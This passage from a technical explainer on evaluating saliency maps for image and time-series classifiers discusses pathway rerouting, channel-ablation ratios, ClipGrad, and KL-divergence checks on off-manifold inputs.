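If a map relies on the evidence behind the original prediction, $\rho$ should be low. It was between 0.36 and 0.46 for the standard methods with reasonably high insertion scores, but 0.79 for EQO with VGG16 and 0.82 with ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly changed any method's score, so the chosen channels did matter for the original images. With the chosen channels off, EQO still scored about 0.58 on VGG16, higher than any standard method scored with the network intact.

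Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting because the altered images lead to the right class through internal features that had little to do with the original prediction. They limit it with ClipGrad, a filter for the optimiser that blocks updates that would push the network's internal values further from those for the original image. Its strictest version made the requested class appear from a black image in only 0.1% of tests, and its insertion scores of 0.512 and 0.590 were a little above those of the best standard methods.

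However, switching off channels can put the network into states that no real image produces, much as deleting pixels can create unrealistic images. $\rho$ can also fail to reveal rerouting. One of the looser versions of ClipGrad had a $\rho$ of 0.42 on VGG16, similar to the standard methods, but produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of channels, the ratio was 0.45 for EQO and 0.47 for AttnLRP, an established method. Testers who want to detect rerouting should therefore use several checks.

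### Measuring how far inputs have strayed

A more direct check compares the network's internal values for the altered and original images. In VGG16's last convolutional block, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO, 1.17 for Integrated Gradients, and 0.57 for Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions. Cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the values, was less useful. It was 0.34 for EQO but 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, which had the worst insertion score. A large departure from the original values is therefore most suspicious when the insertion score is also high, since on its own it does not show that a map has exploited the test.

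An altered image can be on the manifold without being close to the original, since another real photograph would also produce different internal values. To measure how far altered inputs depart from the data as a whole, we can compare their distribution, $\tilde P$, with that of real inputs, $P$. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,P)$. TimeX++, the paper's method for explaining time series classifiers, generates a complete series around the segments it selects and is trained with this divergence as a penalty.

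The direction of the divergence matters. In the two-point data, half of all splices are points that never occur in real data, so $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, while $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\tilde P)$ is only the one bit calculated earlier. The divergence can also be positive when every input is on the manifold. For example, if a generator always produced $(1,1)$, $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,P)$ would be one bit.

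In the Connect Four tournament too, a masker's boards follow a different distribution from the training boards, even though each could have come up by chance. Someone repeating the tournament could measure the difference by training a classifier to distinguish a masker's partial boards from randomly hidden ones with the same number of visible colours. If the classifier did no better than guessing, the masker's patterns would be about as typical of PI-50's training boards as random ones. If it succeeded easily, the masker's win rate might partly depend on how PI-50 handles unusual selections.
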